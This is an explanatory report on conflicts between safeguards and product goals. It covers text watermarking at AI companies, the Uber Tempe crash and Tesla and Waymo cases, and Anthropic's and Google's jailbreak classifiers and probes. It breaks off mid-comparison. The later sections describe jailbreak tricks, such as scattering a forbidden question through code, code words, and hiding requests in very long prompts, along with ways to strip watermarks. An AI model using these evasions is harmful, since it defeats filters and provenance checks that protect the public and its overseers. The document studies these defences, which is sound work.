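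Aaronson's test gives each token a score of −ln(1−r), which is 0.69 for an r of 0.5 and 4.61 for an r of 0.99. In unmarked text, these scores have a mean and standard deviation of 1, so 400 tokens have an expected sum of 400 and a standard deviation of 20 (the square root of 400). A sum of 500 is five standard deviations above the mean, and fewer than two in a million unmarked passages of that length would reach it.

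The strength of the mark depends on how much choice the model had:

| Equally likely next tokens | Average score of a marked token |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.50 |
| 4 | 2.08 |
| 10 | 2.93 |

When only one token is possible, the server picks it whatever its number, so the average is the same as in unmarked text. For this reason, a list of the first hundred prime numbers can't carry this kind of mark. A 400-token passage would have an expected sum of 500 if the model had two equally good options at half the positions and no choice at the rest.

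If that passage were only 100 tokens long, its expected sum would be 125. Unmarked text of that length would average 100, with a standard deviation of 10, so about one unmarked passage in 100 would score as high. That is far too many false positives for a teacher to accuse anyone based on the score. Predictable text also weakens the evidence. If the model had a choice at only one position in ten, 400 tokens would give an expected sum of 420, which is one standard deviation above the unmarked average. It would take 10,000 such tokens to match the strength of the original evidence.

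Editing also weakens the mark, because each r depends on the tokens before it. If the function uses the last three tokens, a position keeps its signal only if it and those three are unchanged. Changing 2% of tokens at random leaves about 92% of positions intact. Changing 25% leaves only 32% intact and lowers the expected sum from 500 to about 432. About one in 17 unmarked passages would exceed that sum. This fits Aaronson's 2022 assessment that the mark would survive a few inserted or deleted words but not a paraphrase by another AI.

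### What OpenAI's surveys found

In the same lecture, Aaronson said that an OpenAI engineer, Hendrik Kirchner, had built a prototype, and that a few hundred tokens seemed enough for a reasonable signal. The hope was to include it in future GPT releases. In *Theory and AI Alignment*, Aaronson later said the scheme could identify ChatGPT's writing with more than 99.9% confidence.

That figure applies only if the model could have written many different answers and the passage is long enough. It also doesn't mean the detector catches 99.9% of ChatGPT's writing. For a 400-token passage, a detector with a threshold of about 465 would wrongly flag one unmarked text in 1,000. The share of marked texts it caught would depend on how predictable they were.

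The Wall Street Journal revealed in August 2024 that OpenAI had the watermarking tool but had not released it. Willison (2024) quotes the newspaper's account, based on internal documents, of two surveys from April 2023. In one, people worldwide supported the idea of an AI detection tool by four to one. In the other, 69% of ChatGPT users thought cheating-detection technology would lead to false accusations, and nearly 30% said they would use ChatGPT less if it added a watermark and its rivals did not.

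These results are compatible because the surveys asked different people different questions, and someone can want other people's essays checked but not their own. The 30% figure is a weak forecast of lost business because people often don't do what they say in surveys they will, and "less" could mean slightly less. If the 30% were otherwise typical users and each cut their use by a third, total use would fall by about 10%.

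The question also assumed that a rival had no watermark. If every chatbot marked its text, nobody could avoid the mark by switching. Aaronson hoped in 2022 that responsible companies might all adopt a watermark as standard if it was cheap and didn't hurt quality. But Willison argued that with several good chatbots available, a determined cheat could use one without a watermark, so a company that added a watermark would put itself at a disadvantage and achieve little.

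According to *Openai chatgpt text watermark cheat detection tool*, which summarises the Journal's report, some OpenAI employees still thought watermarking was effective, while others suggested unproven methods that might be less controversial with users.

### OpenAI's other reasons

OpenAI gave its reasons in an August 2024 update to *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024). It described its method as highly accurate, even after some paraphrasing, but said that people could defeat it by translating the text, having another model reword it, or asking ChatGPT to put a special character between every word and then deleting the characters. The special-character trick would work on Aaronson's scheme because deleting the characters changes the preceding tokens from which the detector calculates r.

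A determined cheat could therefore avoid detection, but many students probably paste in an answer with few changes, and a watermark could catch them. The lack of a watermark would not prove that a student's work was honest, though.

OpenAI also worried that the watermark could stigmatise people who use AI as a writing aid because English is not their first language. This could happen even if the detector made no mistakes. Anthropic began watermarking its Claude models' text in 2026 and warned that the mark may appear in text that Claude only proofread or translated, according to Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026). A student who wrote every argument herself and asked a chatbot to fix the grammar could look like one who wrote nothing. The harm would depend largely on who could use the detector and what they did with the result.

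The third concern was that, as with content filters, even a low false-positive rate would add up to many mistakes across so much text. OpenAI was exploring metadata as an alternative, because a cryptographic signature attached to a text produces no false positives. But this work was at an early stage, and a student who copied plain text into a new document would normally leave the metadata behind.

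OpenAI added that it had put images, video and audio first because they were widely considered riskier. It did not mention the risk of losing users, but Aaronson wrote that OpenAI never deployed the method partly because it feared customers would hate the idea and leave for a competitor.

### Google's version and its live test

Google's SynthID-Text chooses each token through a knockout tournament. With three rounds, the system draws eight candidates from the model's probabilities, often including the same token several times. In every round, the system uses a secret key to give each candidate a new number, and the candidate with the higher number in each pair advances. The winner is added to the text. Its numbers tend to be high, and the detector looks for this pattern.

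The tournament does not favour any token on average, because all the candidates are drawn from the model's own probabilities and the key assigns numbers regardless of a token's probability. If the next word is obvious, all eight candidates may be the same, and the tournament leaves no mark. Aaronson considers the method extremely similar to his own. According to Scimex's *Can we 'watermark' AI-generated text so we know where it came from?*, the method also has a mode that strengthens the mark but slightly reduces quality.

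Google tested the watermark on real users and published the results in *Nature* in October 2024. Axios' *Google DeepMind open sources its AI text watermarking tool* (2024) reports that the researchers compared users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings for about 20 million Gemini responses, with and without the watermark. According to Scimex's summary, the results suggested that the watermark's quality-preserving mode had not made the answers worse. The watermark required negligible extra computing.

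This is strong evidence about quality. If half the responses had the watermark and users rated one response in 100, the test would have had about 100,000 ratings each for watermarked and unwatermarked responses, enough to detect a difference of around half a percentage point.

Google's result helps answer critics such as Gruber (2026), who says in *Anthropic’s ‘Watermark’ Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing* that it is unacceptable for a writing tool to give up any clarity or quality to embed hidden clues. But it doesn't address OpenAI's worry about losing users. A student who plans to hand in a chatbot's essay as her own may give it a thumbs-up and still switch to a chatbot that doesn't mark its text. She doesn't want to be caught, so a more reliable detector would give her more reason to leave. To measure that risk, Google would have had to tell users about the watermark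 and see whether they stayed.

Google also limited the risk by restricting who could use its detector. Aaronson complained that people had to apply for access and that Google had been stingy in granting it, so the tool was of little use to colleagues who wanted to check students' work. Users have less reason to leave over a watermark that few people can detect, which may help explain why Google could release its watermark when OpenAI would not. The restriction also means that Gemini's watermark has offered teachers little protection.

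One technical reason for caution about public detectors is that a cheat could keep editing a text until the detector stopped finding the watermark. Aaronson told AXRP (2023), a podcast about AI safety research, that he would like a scheme that let anyone check for a watermark but required a private key to insert one, though he did not know how to build it.

OpenAI's decision was probably a veto, though serious arguments supported it. OpenAI said the method was highly accurate, and it had no equivalent for text. It had used surveys to study the effect on users, and Aaronson, who worked there, has said on the record that fear of that effect was one of the reasons for holding the watermark back. He invented the scheme and may be inclined to think well of it, but he also acknowledges its weaknesses. The biggest uncertainty is how much cheating or deception the watermark would have prevented,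 since nobody tried it on ChatGPT's users.

### What the companies mark in late 2026

Google watermarks Gemini's text with SynthID, according to the think tank CEPA. OpenAI has attached signed metadata to images since 2024. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) describes how the company added SynthID to images in May 2026 and to audio in July.

OpenAI announced its text watermark on 5 October 2026 in *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* that eligible ChatGPT and Codex users in the European Union were to get it over the following weeks. Business customers who use OpenAI's API can turn it on anywhere in the world, but it is off by default. For now, only approved researchers and expert organisations can use the detector.

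At a target false-positive rate of 1%, the detector found the mark in about 80% of 200-token passages on psychology and 95% of 400-token passages. It did much worse on mathematics, where the model has fewer words to choose from. Changing a quarter of the words reduced detection to 17%. OpenAI was therefore right that text watermarks are fragile, but it released one when the law required it to.

### What the labelling rules require

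Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI to mark its output, including text, "in a machine-readable format" and to ensure that people can detect it as artificial (Edwards, 2026, *Watermarks, Watermarks Everywhere, and not a Stop to Think?*). The rule applies from 2 August 2026, according to Monash Lens' *It’s not cheating, it’s quiet efficiency*, which describes Anthropic as the first major AI lab to apply it to text. Providers have a transition period for marking, according to the Apache Software Foundation's *EU AI Act and copyright*.

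An accompanying EU code of practice covers generated text longer than 200 tokens, or about 150 words, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *AI Is Watermarking Its Own Words*. Providers that follow it must also forbid users to remove the mark. At 200 tokens, OpenAI's detector still missed about one psychology passage in five. OpenAI backed the code in June in *Supporting Europe's work in ensuring a trustworthy AI ecosystem* (2026), which listed marks for images but none for text among the company's current measures.

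California's AI Transparency Act also took effect on 2 August 2026, according to Edwards. The act requires large providers to offer detection tools and to embed information about their origin in AI-generated images, video and audio, but not text, CEPA explains. OpenAI can therefore leave ChatGPT's text unmarked in its home state.

The EU rule gives all providers there the same duty, so a user who dislikes watermarks has fewer alternatives than when OpenAI ran its survey. OpenAI limits automatic marking to the EU, as one would expect if it still feared losing users elsewhere. But the company says it wants "room to learn from real-world use and feedback", which is believable given the detector's weaknesses. Anthropic marks text from its newer models worldwide, so Claude users outside the EU can now move to a rival that doesn't mark its text by default, as nearly 30% of ChatGPT users hinted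 in 2023 that they might.

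## What happens when a smooth ride competes with safety in automated cars?

Outsiders know about OpenAI's unreleased watermark from the company, leaked documents and a researcher who worked there. After a serious crash involving an automated car, by contrast, US investigators can obtain and publish the software's logs. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) does not assign blame, and the law bars people from using its reports to sue for damages, so a company has less to lose by being frank. The NTSB's public file on a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, includes a 16-page *Vehicle Automation Report*.

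Engineers who build automated cars face a false-positive problem like the one in content filters. If a car brakes hard for every shadow, its passengers feel sick and the driver behind may hit it, but if it ignores doubtful warnings, it may hit a person.

### Six seconds on Mill Avenue

At 9:58 pm on 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe when a Volvo SUV hit her at 39 mph and killed her. Uber's self-driving unit was testing its software in the car, with one employee in the driver's seat to take over if necessary. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) sets out what the software did:

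| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label and prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle, not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object, standing still |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle, standing still |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle, driving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and unknown object |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle, standing still |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle, riding along the next lane |
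| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object, partly in the car's path; the software plans to steer round it |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle, fully in the car's path; too late to steer round it |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | An alert sounds and the software plans a gentle slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | The operator takes the wheel |

The sensors detected Herzberg in time, but the software never correctly predicted her path. Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. The software also discarded an object's earlier positions whenever it changed the object's label, and it couldn't calculate a direction of travel from a single position. As a result, it repeatedly treated Herzberg as a new, stationary object while she walked steadily across the road. When a label lasted long enough for the software to predict movement, it assumed that a vehicle or bicycle would stay in its lane.

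Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and its operator training covered jaywalkers. The NTSB concluded that Uber had not adequately managed a risk it should have anticipated.

### The suppressed second

When Uber's software detected an emergency, it delayed hard braking for one second, which the company called "action suppression". The delay gave the software time to check that the hazard was real and the operator time to take over, but the system didn't alert the operator when the delay began.

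The car slowed from 43.2 to 40.5 mph during that second because it was approaching a planned turn. At an average speed of about 41.9 mph, it travelled about 61 feet (19 metres), leaving roughly 12 feet.

After the pause, the software still could not brake harder than 7 metres per second squared (0.71 g), although police tests found that the car could reach 0.92 g on that road. It also could not increase the braking by more than 5 metres per second squared each second. If braking within these limits could not prevent the crash, the car sounded an alert and slowed gently rather than braking hard to make the crash less severe.

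A rough calculation suggests that the slow build-up of braking mattered more than the pause, which has attracted the most attention. At 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was about 73 feet from Herzberg. At the permitted rate of increase, braking would have taken 1.4 seconds to reach its permitted maximum, longer than the car had.

| Braking from 1.2 seconds before impact | Approximate speed at impact |
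|---|---|
| What happened | 39 mph |
| No pause, with Uber's limits at the time | 35 mph |
| No pause, with braking allowed to build up four times as fast | 23 mph |

The last row uses the build-up limit that Uber adopted after the crash and keeps the 0.71 g maximum. A pedestrian is far more likely to survive being hit at 23 mph than at 39 mph. Removing the pause alone would have achieved little, because the software had already wasted more than four seconds before the pause began.

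### The braking system Uber switched off

The Volvo had its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, and both could detect pedestrians. Uber's setup disabled both whenever its own software was driving. According to both companies, the two sets of radar used the same frequencies and might have interfered with each other, and the car's brake module had no way to prioritize one system's commands over the other's.

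Volvo simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg might have walked. With Volvo's system, the car avoided her in 17 of them, because slowing down gave her time to move out of the way, and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, but the British testing group Thatcham Research also recreated the crash on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle. A standard Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed down significantly before hitting it.

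The NTSB found that Uber's software was in some respects worse at avoiding collisions than the system it replaced. By switching that system off, Uber gave up a working safeguard without an equivalent replacement, but the recorded reasons were technical. Uber later solved the technical problems by changing its radar frequencies and agreeing with Volvo on which system should take priority. This shows that a fix was possible, but not that Uber had earlier refused one to save time or money. On the published evidence, switching the system off was a serious mistake, not a case of product requirements overriding a safeguard.

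### Did a demonstration ride decide the braking rules?

Uber told investigators that it suppressed emergency braking because of false alarms. The NTSB had earlier said the purpose was to reduce "the potential for erratic vehicle behavior" (quoted in Connecticut Public, 2018). Erratic behaviour is both dangerous and unpleasant, so this could refer to safety or to a smoother ride.

Business Insider saw internal emails and interviewed seven people who had worked in the unit at the time. It reported in November 2018 that managers wanted to impress Uber's new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, with a ride planned for about April, because they feared he would close the unit. In November 2017, a member of the product team sent a "product requirement document" that allowed only one "bad experience" per ride in a big year-end demonstration. Two days later, several engineers announced by email that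 they were turning off the car's ability to brake hard or swerve in an emergency.

The engineers cited safety. They wrote that sudden manoeuvres could cause accidents if the operator did not take over in time and other drivers were not paying attention, so "it is better to suppress plans with emergency actions in online operation". The NTSB's figures make this concern believable. Uber's cars had 37 crashes and incidents in autonomous mode between September 2016 and March 2018. In 25 of them, another vehicle rear-ended the test car, though nobody has shown how many of those followed sudden braking.

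The link with the product document rests on the timing and on employees' inferences. One said that gentler responses might also give a smoother ride, and others said that engineers could easily smooth the ride by having the car respond to less of what it detected. Khosrowshahi and the unit's head, Eric Meyhofer, played down the report at a staff meeting. Meyhofer suggested that reporters had gone to former employees and outsiders for "sensational bits", but Business Insider replied that all its sources had been working at Uber on the day of the crash.

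Uber clearly knew that it was limiting the car's emergency responses. It remains unproven that a product reason influenced that decision, because the best document about motive, the engineers' email, suggests that it didn't. Settling the question would require a message connecting the "bad experience" target to the braking change.

### From two operators to one

Until autumn 2017, Uber's test cars carried two people. One sat ready to take over, and the other recorded unusual events on a laptop from the passenger seat. Uber then simplified the recording by installing a tablet, and assigned both jobs to the driver. Uber told the NTSB this was an operational decision that let it put more test vehicles on the road.

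Uber was in a hurry to add miles. Business Insider reported that its total rose from one million in September 2017 to more than three million by the time of the crash, and that some employees had warned managers that a lone operator was more likely to lose concentration. A few days before the crash, a lead safety driver emailed Meyhofer to complain about how the company was running the programme. Drivers' main grievance was the switch to one operator.

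This decision is the strongest candidate for a veto. Uber admitted the product reason, employees had reportedly warned of the specific danger, and the tablet replaced the second operator's note-taking but not their watch for hazards. Whether the second operator counted as a safeguard is debatable, since the job was mainly to label events. The NTSB thought they did, describing the second operator as someone who might notice a hazard and whose presence reminded the driver to pay attention.

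The operator in Tempe was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving, and 23 times in the last three minutes. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash and calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react. It said contributing factors included Arizona's weak oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross there, possibly because drugs had impaired her judgement.

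But the board also blamed Uber for failing to plan for inattentive operators. People are very bad at monitoring a machine that seldom fails, and they get worse as it fails less often. Uber filmed its operators but rarely checked the recordings, even though it had caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy in under a year.

Within about two months, Uber had removed one of the two people in the car and made its software depend more heavily on the other. This fits Rasmussen's account of drift well, because each change had a sensible local reason but the combination was dangerous. One engineer told Business Insider that teams often did not know when another team had disabled a feature.

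### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed in December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. By then it had made these changes:

- The Volvo's own warning and braking systems stayed on.
- The software remembered an object's earlier positions after relabelling it, and allowed for jaywalkers.
- The one-second pause was gone, and the car would brake hard even if it could only soften a crash.
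- Each car carried two operators again, and a camera system sounded a chime if the driver looked away for several seconds.
- A new safety department was independent of the development teams, and any employee could ask for testing to stop.

When Uber simulated the crash with its newer software, the car recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. Uber ran the simulation itself and already knew what had gone wrong, so the result is weaker evidence than a test on situations the engineers had not seen.

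Uber also reported no increase in false alarms after it removed the pause, so the pause had done little to prevent them, at least at 25 mph. False alarms might have been more common at 45 mph, because a car at that speed has to react to objects that are further away and harder to identify.

### Tesla and the driver's eyes

Tesla sells cars with Autopilot, which steers and controls speed but needs the driver to keep watching the road. Some of its developers had worried since 2015 that drivers would stop paying attention, according to Jalopnik's *Tesla Didn't Add Eye-Tracking And Steering Wheel Sensors To Autopilot Over Cost*, which summarizes a 2018 Wall Street Journal report. Engineers proposed extra sensors in the steering wheel and a camera to track drivers' eyes.

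Tesla executives, including chief executive Elon Musk, turned these ideas down as too expensive, ineffective and likely to annoy drivers, according to Thubron's *Tesla refutes reports it rejected extra autopilot safety features over costs*. An unnamed source quoted by Ubergizmo (2018) said, "It came down to cost, and Elon was confident we wouldn't need it." Musk replied that this was false and that Tesla had rejected eye tracking "for being ineffective, not for cost".

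Musk's quoted denial does not mention annoyance, which would also be a product reason. General Motors was already selling a system with eye tracking, so one large manufacturer considered the technology good enough to sell, though that doesn't show how well it worked. If Musk was right that eye tracking was ineffective, the decision fails the first test. The claim that this was a veto depends on unnamed sources, and a named executive has contradicted them on cost.

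Tesla instead chose a sensor that detects force on the steering wheel, combined with visual and audio alerts, according to its statement reproduced by Tesla Motors Club (2018). The sensor can detect a hand on the wheel, but not whether the driver is looking at the road or at a phone.

After a fatal crash in Williston, Florida, in 2016, the NTSB had already recommended that six manufacturers of driver-assistance systems "more effectively sense the driver's level of engagement" and alert drivers who stopped paying attention. It found that inattention and overreliance on automation had contributed to that crash and to another in Culver City, California, in January 2018. Tesla began using a camera inside the car to monitor drivers in 2021.

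In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States after the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator, found that Autopilot's controls might not do enough to prevent misuse. The remedy was a software update with more prominent alerts. In April 2024, NHTSA began investigating whether the update had worked.

In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami reached a similar view of an older crash. A Tesla on Autopilot had hit and killed Naibel Benavides in Florida in 2019 while its driver was reaching for a dropped phone. The jury held Tesla 33% responsible for her death and ordered the company to pay about $243 million. Tesla said the driver alone was to blame because he had overridden Autopilot by keeping his foot on the accelerator.

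Tesla has since given drivers more freedom to look away, after they asked for fewer interruptions. In December 2025 Musk said that the latest version of Full Self-Driving, the company's more capable system, would let people text at the wheel depending on the traffic around them, though most American states ban texting while driving. As long as the car needs a human backup, the NTSB's findings on complacency suggest that attention becomes more necessary as the software improves, because a driver who has seen the system work for months is the least likely to notice when it fails. Tesla could argue that better software makes constant attention less necessary, but that argument would work only if the car no longer needed a human backup.

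In 2018, Musk also defended Tesla more broadly as the "safest car on road". But a car can protect people well in a crash and still do too little to keep its driver alert. Tesla has also published figures showing many more miles between crashes with Autopilot than for the average American car, but people use Autopilot mostly on motorways, where there are fewer crashes per mile anyway. A fair test would compare similar Tesla drivers on similar roads, with and without stricter monitoring.

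### Waymo's "confidently assertive" cars

Robotaxis from Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, have no driver to monitor. They were famous for their caution and would let almost anyone go first. By June 2025, they had started to roll forward at crosswalks before a pedestrian had finished crossing, which SFist (2025) described as common among human drivers but technically illegal.

Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, confirmed that the company had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive". *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025) quotes him as saying this was "really necessary for us to actually scale this up in San Francisco", so growth was an acknowledged reason. Ludwick also argued that overly passive cars disrupt traffic. He gave the example of a car that gets stuck behind a parked delivery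 truck and must either block the road or cross a double yellow line.

Some of the behaviour Bindley describes is harder to defend. Police in San Bruno stopped a Waymo after watching it make an illegal U-turn, and another Waymo changed lanes without signalling. Waymo would not comment on specific incidents but said it designs its cars to respect the rules of the road.

Whether Waymo's earlier caution was a safeguard depends on the manoeuvre. Waiting for a pedestrian to finish crossing leaves room for a stumble or a change of mind, so shortening the wait to save time would meet the definition of a veto if the wait had prevented injuries. Refusing to pass a parked truck protects hardly anyone. Waymo has published no breakdown of which driving habits it changed or how it expected each change to affect safety.

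### School buses and construction zones

In the United States, drivers must stop for a school bus that is letting children on or off. Waymo issued a recall in December 2025 for a defect that could make its cars pass such buses, sometimes after slowing or stopping. NHTSA opened a new query into 2,895 vehicles in November 2026 because most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo said it had finished updating the software, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

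*La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports that schools in Austin recorded 19 violations and schools in Atlanta recorded six. Waymo says it has received no school bus citations since March 2026. That is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that the violations stopped, because a citation depends on somebody seeing the car and reporting it.

The company has had similar trouble with roadworks. It paused freeway rides in May 2026 and told the federal government in June that its cars had entered closed freeway work zones more than a dozen times. It resumed the rides later that year. On 5 November, three of its cars drove into a closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, California. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic, and an officer had to swerve in front of it.

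California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling the repeated incursions "an imminent hazard to public safety" (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). The order applied only to California, but Waymo also paused freeway rides in its other markets, while continuing to carry passengers on ordinary streets (Technopolis News, *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide*, 2026). Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents", but the department saw a pattern that had continued despite an earlier restriction and Waymo's attempts to fix it. The regulator will lift the ban only when Waymo shows that its cars can reliably handle roadworks and emergency vehicles.

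Waymo's strongest evidence is its crash record. It calculates that its driverless cars have 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers, and 95% fewer with serious injuries. The second figure was 91% in December 2025, after 100 million driverless miles. These are the company's own comparisons, and the mix of roads may have changed in between, but they show no sign that a more assertive driving style has made serious crashes more common.

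Crash figures are much less useful for judging safety around school buses. A car that illegally passes a bus and hits nobody does not appear in them. Suppose one such pass in 1,000 injures a child. The 25 violations the schools counted would then have had only about a 2.5% chance of causing an injury, so a record without injuries would be weak evidence that the cars were safe. Regulators have good reason to act on violations like these before anyone gets hurt, even when a company's overall record is much better than that of human drivers.

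None of the reports establishes that the assertive style caused the violations. MotorBiscuit discusses the Austin school bus cases alongside Waymo's change in driving style, which suggests a link, but Bindley's article does not mention school buses or construction zones. A car that stops for a bus and then pulls away may be driving assertively, but it could equally have misread the bus's lights or mistaken the bus for a parked vehicle, the kind of obstacle Waymo had taught its cars to go round. That last explanation would connect the violations to the change in style, and Waymo's logs could confirm or rule it out by showing why each car moved off. NHTSA's query covers the causes of the later incidents, so investigators may eventually find out.

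## Can engineering make safeguards cheap enough to keep?

Some conflicts between a safeguard and a product target exist only because nobody has yet built the safeguard well. After the Tempe crash, Uber removed a one-second pause that it had added to deal with false alarms, and reported no increase in false alarms. Anthropic has published an unusually full record of an attempt to resolve such a conflict. In early 2025, it described a prototype filter that was meant to block requests for help with weapons of mass destruction but refused about 44% of traffic. A year later, it had a version that flagged 0.05% of traffic and added about 1% to computing costs.

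### From written rules to training data

The filter is meant to stop jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) focuses mainly on "universal" jailbreaks, which work on nearly every question in a subject. An amateur who wants to make a chemical weapon needs detailed, reliable answers to many questions in a row, so a single answer is of limited use.

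Anthropic starts with a list of rules in ordinary English, which it calls a constitution. The rules describe both forbidden content, such as how to acquire or purify restricted chemicals, and permitted content, such as high-school chemistry and the properties of household products. Without the permitted list, a classifier might learn to flag any mention of chemicals.

A language model without safety training then writes requests that cover each rule, along with harmful and harmless answers to them. Anthropic translates and paraphrases these examples and disguises them with known jailbreak tricks, so the classifier learns to recognise the same request in many forms. It also adds harmless requests collected from contractors. When a new danger appears, staff can edit the rules and generate new examples without waiting for real misuse.

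Anthropic uses this data to train two classifiers. One checks the user's prompt. The other scores the answer after every token, estimating whether the complete answer will be harmful, and stops the text if the score passes a threshold. The user can therefore read the answer as it arrives.

### The prototype and the 2025 version

Anthropic built the prototype to be as hard to break as possible. It invited 405 people to attack it, about 183 of whom actively took part, and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that could get it to answer ten questions about weapons. Anthropic estimates that they spent more than 3,000 hours on it. No jailbreak they reported got the prototype to answer all ten questions with even half the detail that an unprotected model would give.

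This was less impressive than it sounds, because a filter that refuses 44% of all requests is bound to be hard to get past. No company could have sold a product with that filter. Sharma and colleagues therefore built a second version, covering only chemical weapons, with smaller classifiers, a much longer list of permitted content and new thresholds.

In a test with 5,681 automated attacks that used disguises absent from the training data, the model blocked 14% by itself and more than 95% with the classifiers. On a random sample of 5,000 conversations from Anthropic's chatbot site, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. They also increased compute use by 23.7%.

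The refusal rate was low partly because the rules covered a narrow subject. When Sharma and colleagues applied the improved method to the prototype's broader rules, which also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, it wrongly refused about 1.74% of traffic. People asking about chemistry also noticed the filter more than other users. A product team would still have had a strong reason to object to the safeguard because it needed nearly a quarter more computing.

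### A cheap check before a costly one

Most requests are obviously harmless, so examining all of them thoroughly is wasteful. A company can screen everything with a quick check and pass only the suspicious requests to a more thorough one. Suppose the quick check uses 1% of the computing needed to write an answer and the thorough check uses 25%. If the quick check passes on 5% of requests, the total overhead is 1% + (5% × 25%), or 2.25%. Users don't have to wait for the second check on the other 95% of requests.

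| Share of traffic sent to the thorough check | Total overhead |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1.25% |
| 5% | 2.25% |
| 20% | 6% |
| 100% | 26% |

Staging the checks also reduces wrongful refusals. If the screen flags 5% of harmless requests and the thorough check clears 99% of those, the system refuses only 0.05% of harmless traffic. The screen can be oversensitive because its false alarms usually just use a little more computing, without annoying users.

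The disadvantage is that the thorough check cannot catch attacks that the initial screen misses. If the screen catches 98% of attacks and the thorough check catches 95% of those, about 7% of attacks get through. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warn in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* that an attacker who gets the weaker screen to classify a harmful prompt as harmless avoids the thorough check.

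*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic's next system used staging. The researchers first had to block two kinds of attack. Attackers had scattered a forbidden question through computer code and asked the model to reassemble it. They had also told the model to use code words, such as "food flavorings" for chemical ingredients, so that a classifier checking only the answer would find nothing wrong. The researchers replaced the two classifiers with one that checks the answer together with the question. Attackers then found fewer than half as many serious weaknesses per attempt, but the new classifier needed 50% more computation than the old pair.

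Splitting this classifier into two stages, along with other improvements, cut its cost by a factor of 5.4. Staging accounted for only part of the saving, because a newer model and more efficient software had made the second-stage classifier three times cheaper even when used alone. The first-stage screen made up about 77% of the remaining cost, since every conversation still had to pass through a small language model. Saving much more would require a screen that was nearly free.

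### Reading the model's own activity

While a language model works out its next word, it produces long lists of numbers called activations, which it normally discards. A linear probe multiplies each of these numbers by a learned weight and adds the results to get a score for harmfulness. The probe needs little extra computation because the main model has already produced the activations. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues calculated that a probe on one of Google's open models would need about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate small language model would need about eight billion, or 21,000 times as many.

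A single odd word can produce a high score, so the system smooths the scores over time. In one version, each new average is half the previous average plus half the latest score. One score of 0.9 among zeros raises the average only to 0.45, while three in a row raise it to 0.79. With a threshold of 0.6, only the run of three would trigger the probe.

In Anthropic's final design, a probe screens every conversation and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier. The system then combines the two scores, which works better than using either alone because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes. The researchers compared four designs:

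| Design | Computing, relative to the older pair | Serious weaknesses found per 100,000 attempts | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100% | 1.9 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 0.9 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 28% | 0.9 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with a probe | 3.5% | 0.5 | 0.050% |

The saving in computing is large and convincing. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the total computing overhead at roughly 1% for Claude Opus 4.0, one of its larger models at the time. The same announcement reports a 0.05% refusal rate from a month-long trial on real traffic in December 2025. It describes this as an 87% drop from the original system, but that figure compares the new rate with a 0.38-point rise in refusals measured a year earlier on a different system. In the researchers' own comparison, refusals fell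 by about a third, and the version without a probe had even fewer.

The evidence for better protection is weaker. Attackers found one serious weakness in 198,000 attempts on the final design. If it had been only as strong as the older pair, they would have found about 3.7 on average, with a 12% chance of finding one or none. Nobody found a universal jailbreak in more than 1,700 hours, but experts outside the bounty programme found some for the two-stage version, using automated tools and considerable effort.

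### Where Google's probes failed

Google DeepMind has also put probes into Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) explain that this is difficult because malicious requests closely resemble the everyday work of people who defend computer systems, and because a probe that does well on one kind of prompt can fail on another.

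Their simplest probe, trained on short prompts, missed 99% of attacks placed in very long ones, typically hundreds of thousands of tokens of computer code. It averaged its scores over the whole prompt, so a 100-token request among 900,000 tokens barely changed the result. Probes that used only the highest-scoring tokens caught these attacks, but one such probe also flagged 82% of harmless long prompts. The team selected a design that averages the scores within ten-token windows and uses the highest average. It flagged 1.2% of harmless long prompts.

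The team compared this probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a complete language model that they instructed to act as a classifier:

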